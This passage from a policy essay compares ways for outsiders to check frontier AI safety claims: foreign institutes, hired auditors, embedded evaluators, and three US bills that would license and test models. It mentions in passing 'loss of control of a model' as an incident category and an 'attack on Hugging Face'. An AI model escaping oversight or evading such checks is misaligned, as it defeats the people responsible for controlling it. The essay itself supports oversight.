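Outsiders don't always need the NSA's results if another competent institute tests the same model. UK AISI can do this when a developer gives it access, and it needs approval to publish from the British government rather than the White House. It has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. If its results differed greatly from an American official's claim, people would at least have grounds to ask for an explanation.

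The American government can still hinder UK AISI, as it did when its export controls interrupted the institute's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute may also have to protect information it receives from American agencies. It can't directly check a claim like Warner's because it has no right to attack American military networks. CAISI could provide a second public assessment if the administration granted Senator Budd's request to let it resume publishing.

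The outside auditors that companies are due to hire under the September accord could become another source. They could compare a company's public claims with the company's test logs and find, for example, that it had left failed attempts out of a system card.

But the companies hire the auditors, and the reports go to their own boards. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. An auditor without a clearance also can't check the company's tests against the NSA's. AI auditors have no method as settled as the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors follow. For outsiders to benefit, each company would have to publish the auditor's conclusions, what the auditor examined, and what the company refused to show.

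Better access would also help. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would put independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Evaluators who work alongside the engineers are more likely to hear about a test that is missing from the official file, but they may also find it harder to criticise the engineers after a year in the same office.

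### The three bills

Congress could make some of these checks compulsory. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills on 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But the bills differ on who would do the testing, which affects who could keep the results secret.

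The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, including their risk thresholds and how they use outside assessors. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Each large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, and the developer and auditor could have no financial interest in each other apart from the auditor's fee. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

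The government would learn more than the public. Federally licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would send their reports through a secure channel to the Commerce Department, which would have to protect trade secrets. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports, which would give them more than they can get under Executive Order 14409.

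The department could also set standards for how companies justify redactions in their published documents, though the July text says only that it "may" do so. Such standards could be a real improvement, because California, New York and Illinois mostly let the company make the first decision on what to redact.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody is hurt, and any loss of control of a model, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify. Trahan's revision could change any of this. She published a summary of it on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not released the text.

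Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on private verification organisations. Customers would know from the licence that a regulator had approved the model, which Astra's buyers could not infer from its voluntary review. But customers would not learn from the licence alone how the model had scored or how close it had come to failing.

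Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three on safety. It could be the weakest on openness, because the government may classify results that its own employees produce. The government would have more trouble classifying a private organisation's findings, although trade-secret rules might keep those from the public anyway.

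*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) contains promises of incident reporting and "increased transparency from frontier labs". These cover what companies must disclose. The announcement contains no similar promise about agencies and does not mention the classified benchmarking process or reports to Congress. A sponsor of any of the three bills could fill this gap with a short clause requiring the regulator to publish the number of tests each year and a summary of each one, and to let GAO read the rest.

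The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would mainly increase what the NSA knows. Developers would have to give the agency their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no public report.

Even a well-drafted law would take time to help. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. In early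 December, Maloy was the only Republican among the three bills' lead sponsors.
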